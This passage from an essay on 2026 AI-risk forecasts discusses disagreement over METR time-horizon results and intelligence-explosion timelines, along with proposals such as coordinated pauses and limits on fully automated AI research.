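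The warnings of 2026 are a reasonable test of Yudkowsky's prediction about disagreement, which has held up well so far. Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Yet within two weeks Naam was arguing that these forecasts were badly wrong, and Smith was arguing that the debate about an explosion was the wrong one to have.

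Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because forecasters have had to revise in both directions. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November reading was 27 hours, close to the original median, though on harder tasks. That makes it hard to tell whether the March result was a false alarm.

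Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when applied to action, because people can support the same precaution for different reasons. Anthropic wants a verifiable way for companies in several countries to slow or pause together. It adds that a company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a speed limit on capabilities. Narayanan doesn't think an explosion is close, but he considers a research process with no people in it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power. These are still proposals, but people could support a rule against fully automating AI research without human oversight even if they disagreed about when an explosion would come.
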